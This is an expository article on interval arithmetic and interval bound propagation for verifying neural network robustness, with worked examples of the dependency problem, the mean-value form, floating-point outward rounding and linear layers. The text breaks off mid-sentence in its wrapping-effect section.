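# Interval arithmetic and the image of a function: why interval bounds on neural networks are loose

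## Background: functions, boxes and ReLU networks

Interval arithmetic computes with ranges of numbers instead of single numbers. If one plank is between 2 and 3 metres long and another is between 5 and 7, the two laid end to end must measure between 7 and 10 metres. Numerical analysts use the method to bound rounding and measurement errors. Computer scientists also apply it to neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic, to prove statements about infinitely many inputs at once. For example, they might prove that no slight change to the brightness of a photograph's pixels will alter the label a network gives it.

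The usual procedure is interval bound propagation (IBP), which computes a range for every number in the network, layer by layer. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, say that it takes about as much computation as two ordinary runs of the network. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) places it at the core of all recent state-of-the-art methods of certified training, in which developers train a network so that proofs of this kind will succeed. The ranges are always correct, but on many networks they are far wider than the range of outputs the network can produce, and if they are too wide, the proof fails. Explaining the extra width requires separate terms for the outputs that a function takes, the smallest box around those outputs and the box that a program computes,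 because all three can differ.

### Images, boxes and hulls

Let f be a function that turns a list of numbers into another list of numbers, and let B be a set of inputs. The image of B under f is the set of all outputs that f takes on B:

f(B) = { f(x) : x in B }

This definition doesn't specify how to compute the image. If f(x) = x² and B is the interval [-1, 2], the image is [0, 4], whether or not anyone knows how to compute it.

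A closed interval [l, u] consists of l, u and every number between them. A box is a product of closed intervals, one for each coordinate. In two dimensions it is a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes, and a single point is also a box, with all its intervals of width zero. One can describe a box by its lower and upper ends, or equally well by its centre c and its radius r, which holds one number for each coordinate:

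c = (l + u) / 2 and r = (u - l) / 2, so that l = c - r and u = c + r

The interval [-1, 3], for instance, has centre 1 and radius 2. Gowal and colleagues use the centre and radius for the linear steps of a network, where this form needs two matrix multiplications instead of four. They use the lower and upper ends for the nonlinear steps.

The interval hull of a set is the smallest box that contains it. For an image f(B), the hull runs in each output coordinate from the infimum to the supremum of that output over B, which are the smallest and largest values when f attains them (Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan, 2023, *A Toolbox for Fast Interval Arithmetic in numpy*). Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) call it the l-infinity hull in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, and Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) call it the optimal box in *Understanding Certified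 Training with Interval Bound Propagation*.

An enclosure is a set meant to contain the image f(B). It is sound if it contains all of f(B), however much larger it is. For x² on [-1, 2], the intervals [0, 4], [-2, 4] and [-1000, 1000] are all sound, but [0, 3.9] is unsound because it misses the values above 3.9.

Bounds stay sound when functions are chained. Suppose a function applies g and then h. If a box E contains g(B) and a box F contains h(E), then F contains every output of the chain for inputs in B, because every intermediate value lies in E. A program can therefore work through a network one step at a time, and the final box is sound as long as each step is. However, choosing the smallest box at every step does not always give the smallest box for the whole network.

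On a real computer, the guarantee also requires that rounding never remove numbers from an interval. If a program keeps two decimals and stores [0, 1/3] as [0, 0.33], the interval no longer contains 1/3 and the guarantee is lost. Careful implementations round lower ends down and upper ends up, but not every tool does this. Harapanahalli and colleagues leave the treatment of floating-point error to a future version of theirs. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025) instead defines the interval operations directly on floating-point numbers, the finite set of numbers computers calculate with, so the resulting box contains every output of the network as the machine computes it.

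### One output and several outputs

A continuous function with a single output maps a closed, bounded box onto an interval. The function attains its minimum over the box at some point p and its maximum at some point q. The straight line from p to q stays inside the box, and along it the output takes every value between the minimum and the maximum. The image is therefore exactly the interval from the minimum to the maximum, so it equals its own interval hull. Since an interval can describe the outputs exactly, any excess must come from how a program computes the endpoints.

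The image of a function with several outputs is usually not a box. For example, the image of f(x) = (x, x) on the interval [-1, 1] is a diagonal line segment, while its interval hull is the square from -1 to 1 in both coordinates. The corner (1, -1) is in the hull but is never an output. The image need not be convex either (a set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points). The function f(x) = (x, max(0, x)) on [-1, 1] traces a bent line from (-1, 0) through (0, 0) to (1, 1), and the midpoint of its ends, (0, 1/2), is not on it. Gowal and colleagues illustrate the same effect for an image classifier, where the set of possible inputs starts as a box, changes shape at every layer, and ends as a complicated non-convex set.

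The impossible points in the hull can affect a proof only if the statement to be proved links several outputs. Such a statement can hold on the image and fail on the hull, as "the two outputs are equal" does for the copying function. A statement about each output separately, such as "the second output never exceeds 1", is true of the image exactly when it is true of the hull.

### ReLU networks and a running example

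A feed-forward neural network is a function composed of layers, each of which takes its numbers from earlier layers and never loops back. In the plainest design, which Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, describes step by step, two kinds of operation alternate. The first is an affine map, Wx + b: each output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, with the weights in the matrix W and the constants in the vector b. The second is an activation function, which acts on each number by itself and makes the network nonlinear. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is a very common choice:

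ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

It replaces negative numbers by zero and leaves all others as they are. A network with two hidden layers, meaning layers between input and output, then has the form

f(x) = W3 · ReLU(W2 · ReLU(W1 · x + b1) + b2) + b3

The last layer is affine and has no ReLU after it. The convolutional layers of image classifiers, which apply the same small set of weights to every region of an image, are also affine maps, so the description covers them. Affine maps and ReLU are continuous, so any network built from them is continuous too. By the argument above, the values that each output takes over a box of inputs form exactly one closed interval.

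One very small network will serve as an example throughout. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each free to take any value in [-1, 1] independently of the other. From these it computes

a1 = x1 + x2
a2 = x1 - x2
y = ReLU(a1) + ReLU(a2)

These formulas are the first part of a slightly larger network. Zhong, Ta and colleagues (2021) work through that network by hand in *Scalable and Modular Robustness Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, and they take it from *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019).

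The true range of y is [0, 2]. A sum of two ReLUs equals the largest of four numbers: zero, the first argument, the second argument, and their sum. Here those numbers are 0, x1 + x2, x1 - x2 and 2·x1. None of them can exceed 2, and y reaches 2 at (1, 0) and 0 at (-1, 0).

IBP instead computes bounds of [-2, 2] for both a1 and a2, then [0, 2] for each ReLU output, and adds the last two intervals to get [0, 4]. This interval is sound but twice as wide as the true range, even though every step of the calculation is correct.

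### The robustness question

Most work on interval bounds for networks concerns classifiers. A classifier computes a score, or logit, for each class and picks the class with the largest score. It is robust if small changes to the input do not change which class it picks. Albarghouthi's example of a robustness failure is a driving system whose cameras miss a lightly vandalized stop sign.

The inputs that differ from a given input x0 by at most ε in each coordinate form a box with centre x0 and radius ε, also called an l-infinity ball. In a monochrome picture, each pixel of brightness r becomes the interval [r - ε, r + ε] (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020, *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*). The classifier is robust at x0 if the correct class t of x0 has the highest score at every point of this box. The intervals may also differ between coordinates, for instance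 when one coordinate is a distance and another an angle.

Testing cannot prove that a network classifies every point in a box correctly, because the box contains infinitely many points. Gowal and colleagues show an image of a handwritten eight for which a strong search, with 200 steps and 10 random restarts, found no misclassified variant within ε = 0.1. An exhaustive method then found one that the network labelled as a two.

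For each wrong class i, the score difference is the score of class i minus the score of the true class t. The classifier is robust exactly when all these differences are negative throughout the input box. A sound enclosure of the differences therefore proves robustness if it contains only negative numbers, but an enclosure that contains other numbers does not necessarily disprove it. (*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) states the task with the sign reversed, as a search for sound lower bounds on the lead of the true class.) Mao and colleagues prove that a continuous classifier is robust if and only if every upper end of the interval hull of the differences is below zero. The hull may contain combinations of differences that never occur together, but this does not affect the result because the condition checks each difference separately.

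Enclosing the differences between class scores directly can give tighter bounds than enclosing each score separately. Suppose an input x ranges over [0, 3], and the scores of two classes are x and x - 1. The first class always wins by 1. But the scores range over [0, 3] and [-1, 2], and from these intervals alone we can conclude only that the second score minus the first lies in [-4, 2]. Gowal and colleagues avoid this loss of precision at the output by merging the subtraction into the network's last affine layer before computing the bound.

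A loose enclosure does not help prove that the network fails. If its upper end is zero or more, the network may fail somewhere in the box, or the enclosure may reach zero only because it contains values that the network never produces. The interval alone does not show which is the case. In the running example, "y is always below 3" is true and "y is always below 1" is false, but the IBP range [0, 4] leaves both undecided. An interval wholly above zero would prove failure, but this does not arise in practice, because a classifier that is right at x0 has negative differences there, and every sound enclosure must include them. Proving failure requires either an input on which the classifier is wrong or the exact maximum.

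In several small published examples, interval bounds are too loose to prove a property that holds. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, imagine a network that steers an unmanned aircraft and must keep the steering angle below 20. The true range is [6, 16], but plain interval arithmetic gives [0, 22], which cannot confirm that the requirement is met. In an example by Mao and colleagues, the largest score difference is -0.3, so the classifier is robust, but the IBP upper bound is 0.6. Mirman and colleagues present a robust network whose answer depends on the sign of its one output. For each of three neighbouring input intervals, IBP returns [-1, 1], which does not determine the sign.

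Verification methods that can leave a true statement unproved in this way are called incomplete, and IBP is one of them. Complete methods always reach the right answer if they run to the end, but in the worst case they have to check an enormous number of cases. Gowal and colleagues' largest model for small colour images had about 230,000 hidden units. They gave their exact solver ten minutes per image before falling back on an approximation that needs less computation.

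## The ideal interval extension and the ones that can be computed

In the running example, IBP gave [0, 4] for an output that ranges only over [0, 2]. The calculation used interval addition, subtraction and ReLU, and each operation returned the smallest correct interval for its operands. The excess must therefore come from how the operations combine.

### Rules for single operations

An interval operation takes intervals as operands and returns the smallest interval that contains every result of the ordinary operation on numbers drawn from them. For two intervals [a, b] and [c, d], the sum runs from a + c to b + d, and the first interval minus the second runs from a - d to b - c. The product runs from the smallest to the largest of the four numbers ac, ad, bc and bd.

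Subtraction pairs a with d because x − y is smallest when x is as small as possible and y is as large as possible. Multiplication needs four products because the signs can vary. For fixed y, xy is linear in x, so its extremes over [a, b] occur at a or b. The same holds for y when x is fixed, so the minimum and maximum over both variables each occur at one of the four pairs of endpoints. For division, 1/[c, d] is [1/d, 1/c] if [c, d] doesn't contain zero.

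A continuous function g that never decreases maps [a, b] exactly onto [g(a), g(b)], and one that never increases maps it onto [g(b), g(a)]. The exponential function and ReLU never decrease, so ReLU, for example, maps [a, b] onto [max(0, a), max(0, b)]. If a function changes direction, the bounds also depend on its values at any turning points inside the interval. Squaring maps [-1, 2] onto [0, 4], not the [1, 4] that the endpoints alone would give, because the square has its minimum at zero.

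Addition is just as simple with centres and radii, since the centres add up and so do the radii. Multiplication is less convenient. A common formula multiplies the two centres and takes a radius large enough for the interval to contain every possible product. ENS de Lyon's lecture slides *Introduction to Interval Arithmetic* (2025) compare it with the exact rule on [1, 3] · [3, 7], where the exact product is [3, 21] and the centre-radius formula gives [-1, 21]. The two rules agree in a network's affine layers, because one factor of each product is a fixed weight with radius zero.

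Calculating with bounds goes back at least to Archimedes, who enclosed π between 223/71 and 22/7. Rosalind Young studied an algebra of "multi-valued quantities" in her Cambridge thesis of 1931, and Teruo Sunaga developed an interval algebra for numerical analysis in 1958. Ramon Moore defined interval arithmetic in his doctoral thesis of 1962, initially to track rounding errors, and treated it at length in his book *Interval Analysis* (1966). Mathematicians have since relied on it in computer-assisted proofs, including Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture on the densest packing of spheres.

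### From a formula to an enclosure

An interval extension of a function f is a rule that takes an input box B and returns a box containing the image f(B). When B is a single point x, the rule must return exactly f(x), so a rule that returns [-1000, 1000] for every input is not an interval extension. The ideal interval extension returns the interval hull of f(B), which is the smallest box containing f(B), but this definition doesn't provide a method for computing the hull.

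A program can compute the natural interval extension from a formula for f by replacing each variable with an interval, each constant c with the interval [c, c], and each operation with its interval version. IBP does this layer by layer with the formula that defines a network.

The natural interval extension is always sound. To prove this, take any point x in the box B. We show that the value at x of every part of the formula, from single variables up to the whole, lies in the interval computed for that part. This holds for a variable because x lies in B, and it is obvious for a constant. Now suppose that a part combines two smaller parts, whose values u and v at x lie in the intervals computed for them. The interval operation returns an interval that contains the result for every pair of numbers from those two intervals, so it contains the result for u and v. Working up through the formula,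 we find that the interval computed for the whole formula contains f(x). ENS de Lyon paraphrases this result as "Thou shalt not lie" and calls it the fundamental theorem of interval arithmetic.

The proof also shows that precision is lost because the interval operation covers every pair of numbers from the two intervals, even though the function only produces pairs that come from the same x.

No fast program is likely to return the ideal box every time, even for polynomials. Gaganov proved in 1982 that finding the range of a polynomial in many variables over a box is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for it would also solve a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. ENS de Lyon goes through the proof, which turns a puzzle in logic into a polynomial. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "q1 or not q2 or q3", each with at most three terms, and asks whether some choice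 of true and false satisfies all of them at once. Each variable q becomes a number x in [0, 1], where 1 stands for true. The sample clause becomes

1 - (1 - x1) · x2 · (1 - x3)

which is 0 if the clause is false and 1 if it is true, for inputs that are all 0 or 1. The polynomial p is the product of these expressions over all clauses. If some choice satisfies every clause, p reaches 1.

If no choice does, p never exceeds 7/8. Rounding each coordinate of a point to the nearer of 0 and 1 gives a point where at least one clause is false. The expression for that clause is 1 minus a product of factors, each of which equals 1 at the rounded point. At the original point each factor is at least 1/2, and their product is at least 1/8. The expression is therefore at most 7/8 there, and the other clauses can't raise p above that. So even a rough value for the maximum of p would show whether the puzzle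 has a solution.

The natural interval extension of p is quick to compute. For every puzzle of this kind it returns [0, 1], because each factor ranges over [0, 1] and so does every product and every difference from 1. This bound is sound but doesn't help solve the puzzle.

### When the computed interval is exact

The natural interval extension of a function with one output equals the image if each variable occurs only once in the formula and every operation is continuous on the intervals it receives. The proof again works upwards through the formula, now with the stronger claim that the interval computed for each part contains exactly the values that part takes. Suppose the claim holds for two parts that an operation combines, and let u be any number in the first part's interval and v any number in the second's. Some setting of the variables in the first part produces u, and some setting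 of the variables in the second produces v. The two parts share no variables, so a single point of the box can have both settings, and every pair of values occurs. Because the operation is continuous, its results over all these pairs form an interval, and the interval operation returns exactly that interval.

A single neuron before its activation function is a weighted sum in which each input occurs once, so this theorem covers it.

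Continuity is necessary. Let s be a step function that equals 0 for negative x and 1 otherwise, and consider (s - 1/2)², which is always 1/4. On the input [-1, 1], the program encloses the two possible values of s in [0, 1], subtracts 1/2 to get [-1/2, 1/2], and squares that to get [0, 1/4]. The lower end is wrong even though x occurs only once in the formula, because [0, 1] also contains the numbers between the two values of s.

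A formula in which each variable occurs only once gives exact bounds, but a formula with repeated variables can also be exact. The running example can be written as the maximum of 0, x1 + x2, x1 - x2 and 2·x1. The interval version of the maximum takes the largest lower endpoint and the largest upper endpoint. On the input box, the four terms have intervals [0, 0], [-2, 2], [-2, 2] and [-2, 2], so the result is [0, 2], which is exact even though x1 occurs three times. This form is practical only for tiny networks, because a sum of n ReLUs written this way has 2^n terms.

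We can also compute the exact range when variables repeat if f is monotone in each variable, meaning that raising one variable while the others stay fixed either never lowers f or never raises it. The minimum is at the corner of the box where each variable is at whichever end of its interval gives the smaller value, because moving from any point to this corner one variable at a time never raises f. The maximum is at the opposite corner, so two ordinary evaluations of f are enough to find the range.

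For example, the fraction x/(x + y) rises with x and falls with y when both are positive. With both in [1, 3], its minimum is 1/4 at (1, 3) and its maximum is 3/4 at (3, 1). The natural interval extension divides [1, 3] by [2, 6] and gets [1/6, 3/2], though the fraction can't exceed 1. To use the two corners, a program must first establish that f is monotone in each variable. It can compute sound intervals for the partial derivatives over the box and check that none contains both positive and negative numbers.

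### The dependency problem

The simplest case of excess from repeated variables is x - x. Its value is always 0, but for x in [1, 3] interval subtraction gives

[1, 3] - [1, 3] = [-2, 2]

When a program uses interval arithmetic to evaluate x - x for x in [1, 3], it gets [-2, 2] instead of 0 because it treats the two occurrences of x as independent. This kind of overestimation is called the dependency problem. Likewise, dividing [1, 3] by itself gives [1/3, 3] instead of 1, and multiplying [-1, 2] by itself gives [-2, 4], while the squaring rule gives [0, 4]. ENS de Lyon names the dependency problem as one of the two main sources of overestimation. The other is the wrapping effect, which comes from enclosing sets that are not boxes in boxes.

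The terms that should cancel can also be in different intermediate results. *Make Interval Bound Propagation Great Again* (Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that adds 1 + x + 2y and 1 - x - 2y + z, with all three variables in [-1, 1]. The sum is 2 + z, so its true range is [1, 3]. Interval arithmetic encloses the two expressions in [-2, 4] and [-3, 5] and adds these to get [-5, 9], which is seven times as wide as the true range. The x and y terms don't cancel because the program keeps only the two intervals and not the expressions that produced them.

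Two formulas for the same function can therefore have different natural interval extensions. Take f(x) = x(1 - x) for x in [0.4, 0.6]. The function has the value 0.24 at both ends and a maximum of 0.25 in the middle, so its range is [0.24, 0.25]. The natural interval extension computes [0.4, 0.6] for 1 - x as well, and multiplies:

[0.4, 0.6] · [0.4, 0.6] = [0.16, 0.36]

The product could equal 0.36 only if both factors were 0.6 at once, but they always add up to 1. Expanding the formula to x - x² gives a wider interval, because [0.4, 0.6] minus [0.16, 0.36] is [0.04, 0.44]. Completing the square instead gives 1/4 - (x - 1/2)², in which x occurs only once. Here x - 1/2 lies in [-0.1, 0.1] and its square in [0, 0.01], so the result is the exact range, [0.24, 0.25], as the theorem on single occurrence predicts.

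ENS de Lyon makes the same comparison for x² - x + 1 over [-2, 1]. The formula as written gives [0, 7], the factored form x(x - 1) + 1 gives [-2, 7], and completing the square gives the true range, [3/4, 7]. All three intervals are sound, so a program can evaluate several forms and intersect the results.

Few functions can be rewritten this way. A fast general method for rewriting polynomials so that each variable appears only once would also compute their ranges quickly. By Gaganov's theorem, that would give fast solutions to problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

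### The mean-value form

Another way to reduce the excess is to use information about slopes. If f is continuously differentiable, the mean value theorem states that for any x in an interval X with centre c, some point ξ between c and x satisfies

f(x) = f(c) + f'(ξ) · (x - c)

Nobody needs to know ξ. It lies in X, so f'(ξ) lies in any sound interval for the derivative over X. Let D be such an interval. The mean-value form is the resulting enclosure:

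f(X) is contained in f(c) + D · (X - c)

For a function of several variables, the enclosure has one such product for each variable, with an interval for the matching partial derivative. Goubault and Putot (2022) credit the enclosure to Moore in *RINO*, which presents a tool for analysing systems controlled by neural networks.

For x(1 - x) on [0.4, 0.6], the centre c is 0.5 and f(c) is 0.25. The derivative 1 - 2x lies in [-0.2, 0.2], and x - c lies in [-0.1, 0.1]. Their product is [-0.02, 0.02], so the mean-value form gives [0.23, 0.27]. The excess width is 0.03, compared with 0.19 for the natural interval extension. The mean-value form is tighter here because it evaluates f exactly at the centre and uses intervals only for the small departure from f(c).

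The advantage grows as the input interval shrinks. The table halves the interval around 0.5 twice.

| Input interval | True range | Natural extension | Mean-value form | Excess, natural | Excess, mean-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0.4, 0.6] | [0.24, 0.25] | [0.16, 0.36] | [0.23, 0.27] | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| [0.45, 0.55] | [0.2475, 0.25] | [0.2025, 0.3025] | [0.245, 0.255] | 0.0975 | 0.0075 |
| [0.475, 0.525] | [0.249375, 0.25] | [0.225625, 0.275625] | [0.24875, 0.25125] | 0.049375 | 0.001875 |

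Each halving reduces the natural excess to about a half and the mean-value excess to exactly a quarter. A lecture from ENS de Lyon gives the general theorem. For an input interval of width w, the error is at most proportional to w for the natural interval extension and to w² for the mean-value form. Numerical analysts call these convergence of order one and order two. According to the lecture, going beyond order two brings little benefit because higher derivatives are hard to compute for functions of many variables.

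In the natural interval extension, each smooth operation turns operands whose widths are proportional to w into a result whose width is also proportional to w. The final interval is therefore at most a constant times w wide, and the excess can't be larger than that. For the mean-value form, the excess is at most a constant times w² because both f and its enclosure stay close to the tangent at the centre c. Over a short interval, the derivative stays within a constant times w of f'(c), and |x - c| is at most w/2. Both f and its enclosure therefore stay within a constant times w² of the tangent, and so of each other.

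Narrowing the input interval doesn't necessarily make the natural interval extension tighter. Tightness is the width of the interval hull divided by the width of the computed interval, so 1 means exact. On [0.1, 0.3], the function x(1 - x) has the range [0.09, 0.21] and the natural interval extension gives [0.07, 0.27], a tightness of 0.6. On [0.15, 0.25], both widths are half as large, so the tightness is still 0.6. On the same two intervals, the mean-value form improves from 0.75 to about 0.86, and it approaches 1 as the interval shrinks further. Around 0.5, where the function is flat, the natural interval extension loses tightness as the interval shrinks, from 0.05 to 0.025 to 0.0125 in the three rows of the table, because the true range narrows faster than the computed one. Splitting an input interval into pieces and taking the hull of the results reduces the excess, but a box with thousands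 of coordinates would need far too many pieces.

On wide inputs, the mean-value form can give looser bounds than the natural interval extension. An example from ENS de Lyon uses x² - x + 1 on [-2, 1], where the derivative ranges over [-5, 1]. The mean-value form gives [-5.75, 9.25], while the natural interval extension gives [0, 7]. The large range of slopes, multiplied by the large distance from the centre, outweighs the benefit of an exact value at the centre.

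Bounds on the derivative can also show which values a function is certain to take. For x² - x on [2, 3], Goubault and Putot start from the centre value 3.75 and a derivative between 3 and 5. A derivative of at most 5 over a distance of 0.5 gives the outer interval [1.25, 6.25]. A derivative of at least 3 means that the function moves at least 1.5 away from the centre value in both directions, so it takes every value in [2.25, 5.25]. The true range, [2, 6], contains this inner interval and lies within the outer one. An inner interval can prove that a system fails, because if it contains a forbidden value, some input produces that value. An enclosure can rarely prove this. In this example the derivative is positive throughout, so the function is monotone and evaluating it at 2 and 3 gives the exact range.

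### Why a kink spoils the faster rate

The argument for order two assumes that the slope varies little over a short interval. ReLU breaks this assumption at zero, where its slope jumps from 0 to 1. The slope of |x| also jumps at zero, from -1 to 1.

For x in [-r, r], the true range of |x| is [0, r]. The function has no derivative at zero, but we can use all slopes between those on the two sides, here [-1, 1]. Mathematicians call this set Clarke's generalised gradient, and Zhou, Shaikh and colleagues (2022), in *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks*, use it to analyse ReLU networks. The mean-value form then gives

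|0| + [-1, 1] · [-r, r] = [-r, r]

The excess is r. Halving r only halves the excess, instead of quartering it, because the interval of slopes is [-1, 1] for every r above zero. ReLU behaves the same way. Its range on [-r, r] is [0, r], and the mean-value form, with slopes in [0, 1], again gives [-r, r].

A rule that treats |x| as a single operation has no excess, but an affine-and-ReLU network has to compute it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(-x). The natural interval extension of that sum is [0, 2r], which also has an excess of r. The intersection of this interval with the mean-value interval [-r, r] is [0, r], the exact range.

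To see the effect of the kink on a network, let both inputs of the running example range over [-r, r] instead of [-1, 1]. The true range of the output is [0, 2r], and IBP gives [0, 4r]. For the mean-value form, the slope with respect to x1 lies in [0, 2] and the slope with respect to x2 lies in [-1, 1], which yields [-3r, 3r]. Both enclosures shrink in proportion to r, so the tightness remains 1/2 for IBP and 1/3 for the mean-value form, however small the input box. On a box where no ReLU input changes sign, the network is an affine function with fixed slopes, and the mean-value form is exact if the program has their exact values. Goubault and Putot restrict themselves to activation functions without such kinks because their inner intervals require differentiability.

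### Outward rounding and what a guarantee covers

The proofs above assume exact real arithmetic. They still hold in floating point if the program rounds lower endpoints down and upper endpoints up (outward rounding), because the rounded interval at each step then contains the unrounded one.

The IEEE 754 standard for floating-point arithmetic has included the necessary rounding modes since 1985. Using them widens the intervals very little, since each rounding changes only the last stored digit, but it slows the computation. ENS de Lyon puts the slowdown at a factor of 4 to 8 at most in theory and around 20 in practice, because changing the rounding mode interrupts the stream of instructions in most processors.

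Many tools for verifying neural networks don't round outward. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) note that a few frameworks already kept rounded bounds, but that most certification algorithms had not considered floating-point error. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) describes a tool that rounds outward in a mode that runs only on CPUs, not GPUs, and that users can turn off for speed. The tool's entry in the report on the yearly verification contest, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), also describes it as sound under floating-point arithmetic. Krukowski and colleagues moved their calculations from Python to a C++ interval library to control rounding. They believed they were the first to do so for networks, but the frameworks that Jia and Rinard list seem to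 contradict this. Zhou and colleagues use intervals with as many digits as the user wants, and they describe their method as fully validated but unable to scale to large networks.

Without such care, a tool may declare a network robust when it is not. Jia and Rinard showed this on image classifiers. A complete verifier reported that no image within a given distance of another would change the label, but they found one that did when the network ran on a real computer. Zombori and colleagues showed in 2021 that numerical errors in the optimisation software inside a verifier can also make its results wrong. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) says that sound verifiers based on bound propagation don't have that particular weakness.

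Szász and colleagues point out that outward rounding guarantees only that the interval contains the network's output in exact arithmetic. In practice, the network also runs in floating point, so its outputs differ slightly from the exact ones and depend on the order of operations. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, 1000 + 4 - 1000 gives 0 from left to right, while 1000 - 1000 + 4 gives 4. Graphics chips and software libraries add numbers in different orders, and the order may change from one run to the next.

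Szász and colleagues prove that an interval calculation with outward rounding always contains the exact result, but may not contain the deployed network's result if the network performs the operations in a different order. If the order is fixed and the interval calculation follows it, with the same precision and rounding rules, the interval also contains the deployed network's result. They tested eight verifiers on networks they had deliberately altered, and every verifier wrongly certified at least some of them. *TorchLean* (2026), on formalising networks in the proof assistant Lean, also warns that floating-point behaviour can invalidate guarantees for an idealised network.

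How much rounding matters in practice depends on where the network comes from. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, examined a different kind of certificate, based on a bound on how fast the outputs can change with the input. He searched for false certificates for three normally trained image classifiers, using ordinary test images and the usual perturbation sizes, and found none. He did find some at perturbations far too small to be of interest, and also at the usual sizes when he assumed that an adversary controlled the weights. For a network from a trusted source, then, rounding error is small compared with the excess width from repeated variables. This can't be assumed for a network from an unknown source. Murray's remedy is to compute a separate bound on the rounding error over the whole set of inputs and require the winning class's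 lead to exceed it.

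## Linear layers: exact for each neuron, loose for the layer as a whole

Without its two ReLUs, the running example would compute a1 + a2, which equals 2·x1 and ranges over [-2, 2]. IBP would return [-4, 4], again twice as wide as the true range, so two affine maps in sequence can produce the excess without a nonlinear function. Papers on verification usually call affine maps linear layers, even when they add a constant. For a chain of such layers, a short formula gives the excess exactly.

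### The centre-radius rule

Suppose a layer computes Wx + b and its input x lies in the box with centre c and radius r. Each input can then be written as x_j = c_j + d_j, where d_j is any number in [-r_j, r_j]. Output i of the layer is

(Wc + b)_i + W_i1·d_1 + W_i2·d_2 + ... + W_in·d_n

The term W_ij·d_j is at most |W_ij|·r_j. It reaches this value at d_j = r_j if the weight is positive and at d_j = -r_j if the weight is negative. The coordinates of a box vary independently, so a single corner of the box makes every term as large as possible at the same time. The opposite corner makes every term as small as possible. Between these two corners the output takes every value in between, because it is continuous. The range of output i is therefore exactly the interval with centre (Wc + b)_i and radius |W_i1|·r_1 + ... + |W_in|·r_n. For the whole layer, the rule is

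new centre = Wc + b
new radius = |W|r

where |W| is the matrix W with every weight replaced by its absolute value. The constants in b move the box but don't change its size.

Suppose a neuron computes 2·x1 - 3·x2 + 1, with x1 in [0, 2] and x2 in [1, 3]. The input box has centre (1, 2) and radius (1, 1), so the output has centre 2 - 6 + 1 = -3 and radius 2 + 3 = 5. The output's range is therefore [-8, 2], with the minimum at (0, 3) and the maximum at (2, 1).

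A program that works with the lower and upper ends, l and u, gets the same interval, but for each bound it has to pair positive weights with one end and negative weights with the other. It therefore splits W into positive and negative parts and multiplies each by both l and u. This takes four matrix multiplications, while the centre-radius form takes two.

Each neuron's interval is exact, so the layer's box is the interval hull of the layer's image, which is the smallest box that contains the whole image.

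### What one layer loses

Each neuron reaches its maximum at a corner that depends on its weights, so different neurons may reach their maxima at different corners. In the running example, a1 = x1 + x2 reaches 2 at (1, 1), while a2 = x1 - x2 reaches 2 at (1, -1). They can't both be 2 at once, because their sum is 2·x1, which never exceeds 2.

The image of the input square is a diamond with corners (2, 0), (0, 2), (-2, 0) and (0, -2) and an area of 8. The interval hull is the square from -2 to 2 in both coordinates, with an area of 16, so half of the hull consists of pairs (a1, a2) that the layer never produces.

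The diamond is a zonotope, which is the image of a box under an affine map. With more dimensions, a zonotope can fill a far smaller share of its hull. Suppose a layer has n inputs in [-1, 1] and n neurons, and each neuron adds or subtracts each input. Suppose also that any two neurons have the same sign on exactly half the inputs. The running example is the case n = 2. For n = 4 the image fills 1/16 of the hull, and for n = 16 it fills about one part in four billion.

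The impossible points can loosen the bounds when a later layer combines several neurons, because IBP then also accounts for neuron values that never occur together.

### Two or more linear layers

Let W be the matrix of the running example's first layer, and let V = (1, 1) be a second linear layer that adds a1 and a2. If we multiply the matrices before computing any bound, we get VW = (2, 0), which is the function 2·x1, and the centre-radius rule gives its exact range, [-2, 2]. If we bound layer by layer instead, the first layer gives a radius of 2 for each of a1 and a2, and the second adds these to get a radius of 4, so the bound is [-4, 4]. The output could reach 4 only if a1 and a2 were both 2, which no input produces.

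In a chain of linear layers, the dependency problem and the wrapping effect describe the same loss. Algebraically, x2 enters a1 with weight 1 and a2 with weight -1, but IBP treats the two contributions as independent, so they don't cancel; geometrically, IBP replaces the diamond with a square.

Mao and colleagues prove the general formula. For a network of L linear layers with matrices W1 to WL and an input box of radius r,

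radius of the interval hull = |WL · ... · W2 · W1| r
radius of the IBP box = |WL| · ... · |W2| · |W1| r

The proof uses only the centre-radius rule. The product of the matrices is one linear layer, so applying the rule to it gives the hull. IBP instead applies the rule L times and takes absolute values each time. Both boxes have the same centre, so in each coordinate the IBP box extends past the hull by the same amount at the lower and upper ends.

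The excess comes from paths of opposite sign between the same input and output. A path passes through one neuron in each hidden layer, and its weight is the product of the weights along it. For a given input and output, let P be the sum of all positive path weights, and let N be the sum of the absolute values of all negative ones. The input's contribution to the output radius is its own radius times |P - N| for the hull, where paths of opposite sign cancel, and times P + N for IBP. The two factors differ by twice the smaller of P and N. In the example, x1 reaches the output along two paths of weight 1 and causes no excess. The two paths from x2 have weights 1 and -1, so P and N are both 1 and the excess is 2, which is the whole gap between the hull's radius of 2 and IBP's radius of 4.

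The formulas also show that neither shrinking the input box nor rescaling a layer's weights makes IBP relatively more precise on a linear network. Halving the input box halves both radii, and multiplying all weights of a layer by the same number scales both boxes equally, so the tightness stays the same in either case.

### The wrapping effect

When a program encloses a set in a box at every step, the excess from one step becomes part of the input to the next, so the enclosure can grow even if the true set does not. This is called the wrapping effect. Moore's classical example is a rotating square, which *Covers for Initial Value Problem* (Zhang, 2026) works through for a width of 0.1.

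A rotation by an angle θ has the matrix

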